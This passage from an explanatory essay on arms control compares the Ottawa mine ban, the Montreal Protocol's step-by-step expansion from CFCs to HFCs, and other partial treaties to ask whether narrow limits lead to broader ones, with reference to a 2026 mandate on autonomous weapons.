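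Løvold, who sides with the treaty's supporters, thinks they will now have to look outside the convention. Opponents of land mines did this in the 1990s, after the same consensus rule had produced only weak limits. They secured a complete ban in the Ottawa Treaty, but without the United States, Russia or China. Five members that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, left the Ottawa Treaty in late 2025 and early 2026 because they wanted mines for their defence. A comprehensive ban among willing states can fail to cover the most important armies and lose members when danger increases.

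### How the Montreal Protocol followed the substitutes

The treaty that protects the ozone layer began as a partial limit and expanded as companies changed chemicals. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. This ozone shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

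The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of three related gases. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Manufacturers were moving to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage to ozone, and in 1992 the members agreed to phase those out as well.

Many companies then adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. In 2016 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by at least 80% over the following decades. The table compares a widely used gas of each kind, using the protocol's values.

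| Gas | Ozone damage per kilogram (CFC-12 = 1) | Warming per kilogram over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) | Year members agreed to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | 1987 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | 1992 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | 2016 |

Each substitute was less harmful than CFC-12 on both measures. Replacing every kilogram of CFC-12 with a kilogram of HFC-134a would have cut warming from these gases by 87%. But demand for cooling was growing quickly, especially in hot countries. If use of HFC-134a had grown to more than 7.6 times the amount of CFC-12 it replaced, the climate benefit would have disappeared. A limit on HFCs was therefore worthwhile even though the switch had reduced harm.

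Several rules helped the protocol to expand:

- **Regular review.** Members reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. A two-thirds majority can speed up cuts to a gas that the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. The majority must include most developed and most developing countries. Members have in practice agreed without voting, but anyone who objects alone knows that the others could outvote them.
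- **Trade restrictions.** Members may not trade the main controlled gases with countries outside the agreement. A country that stayed out to attract CFC factories would have lost most of its customers.
- **Money and time.** Developing countries got later deadlines, and a fund that began work in 1991 has approved more than $4 billion to help them switch.

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

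Compliance with the protocol was also unusually easy to check. Outsiders can measure CFCs in the open air without entering a factory, so the protocol largely avoided the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. No country lost a military advantage by giving up CFCs, and the few large companies that made most of them could profit from selling the replacements.

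Even so, members took 24 years to move from limiting HCFCs to limiting HFCs. Some of the newest refrigerants cause little warming but break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a long-lasting chemical that builds up in water. The protocol doesn't limit these refrigerants, so regulators may have to add limits for another set of substitutes.

### Whether a weak limit crowds out a strong one

Supporters of arms control disagree about whether to accept partial limits. John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that those who want disarmament often welcome partial limits as a step towards eliminating weapons, while those who mainly want to prevent either side from gaining by a first strike tend to see them as a missed chance to solve the whole problem.

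The history of CFCs suggests that partial restrictions can either delay stronger rules or lead to them. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. Public concern faded, and a government plan to restrict other uses stalled in the early 1980s. World production then rose again as manufacturers used more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and cleaning. The spray-can ban may have delayed stronger rules by making the problem seem solved. But within three years, the modest limit of 1987 led to an agreement to phase out CFCs completely.

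Other partial limits also led to broader ones, at very different speeds.

| First limit | What it left open | Agreement that covered the gap | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Half of CFC use | London Amendment, 1990 | 3 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Numbers of cruisers | London Naval Treaty, 1930 | 8 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 21 |
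| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Underground tests | Comprehensive test ban, 1996, not in force | 33 |

These cases are too few to measure how often crowding out happens, and they omit limits that nobody ever extended. They also can't show when the broader agreement would have come without the narrow one. The Biological Weapons Convention committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, but Iraq still used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and the United States resumed producing them in 1987.

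Political change may explain the timing better than the promise does. Vaynman argues in a later book that new leaders or social unrest can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement. States that used to expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this argument because negotiators completed it within a year of the Soviet Union's collapse.

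Whether a narrow agreement grows also depends on who can block it. The ozone treaty's members could tighten an existing limit over one country's objection, and any country that stayed outside lost trade. Ferguson's argument that a narrow agreement gains value by making the next one easier is most convincing under rules like these. The 2026 mandate on autonomous weapons has no such rules. When the experts finish in 2028, Russia or the United States will be able to block a binding text, as they could in Geneva, and by then both may have more of these weapons to protect.
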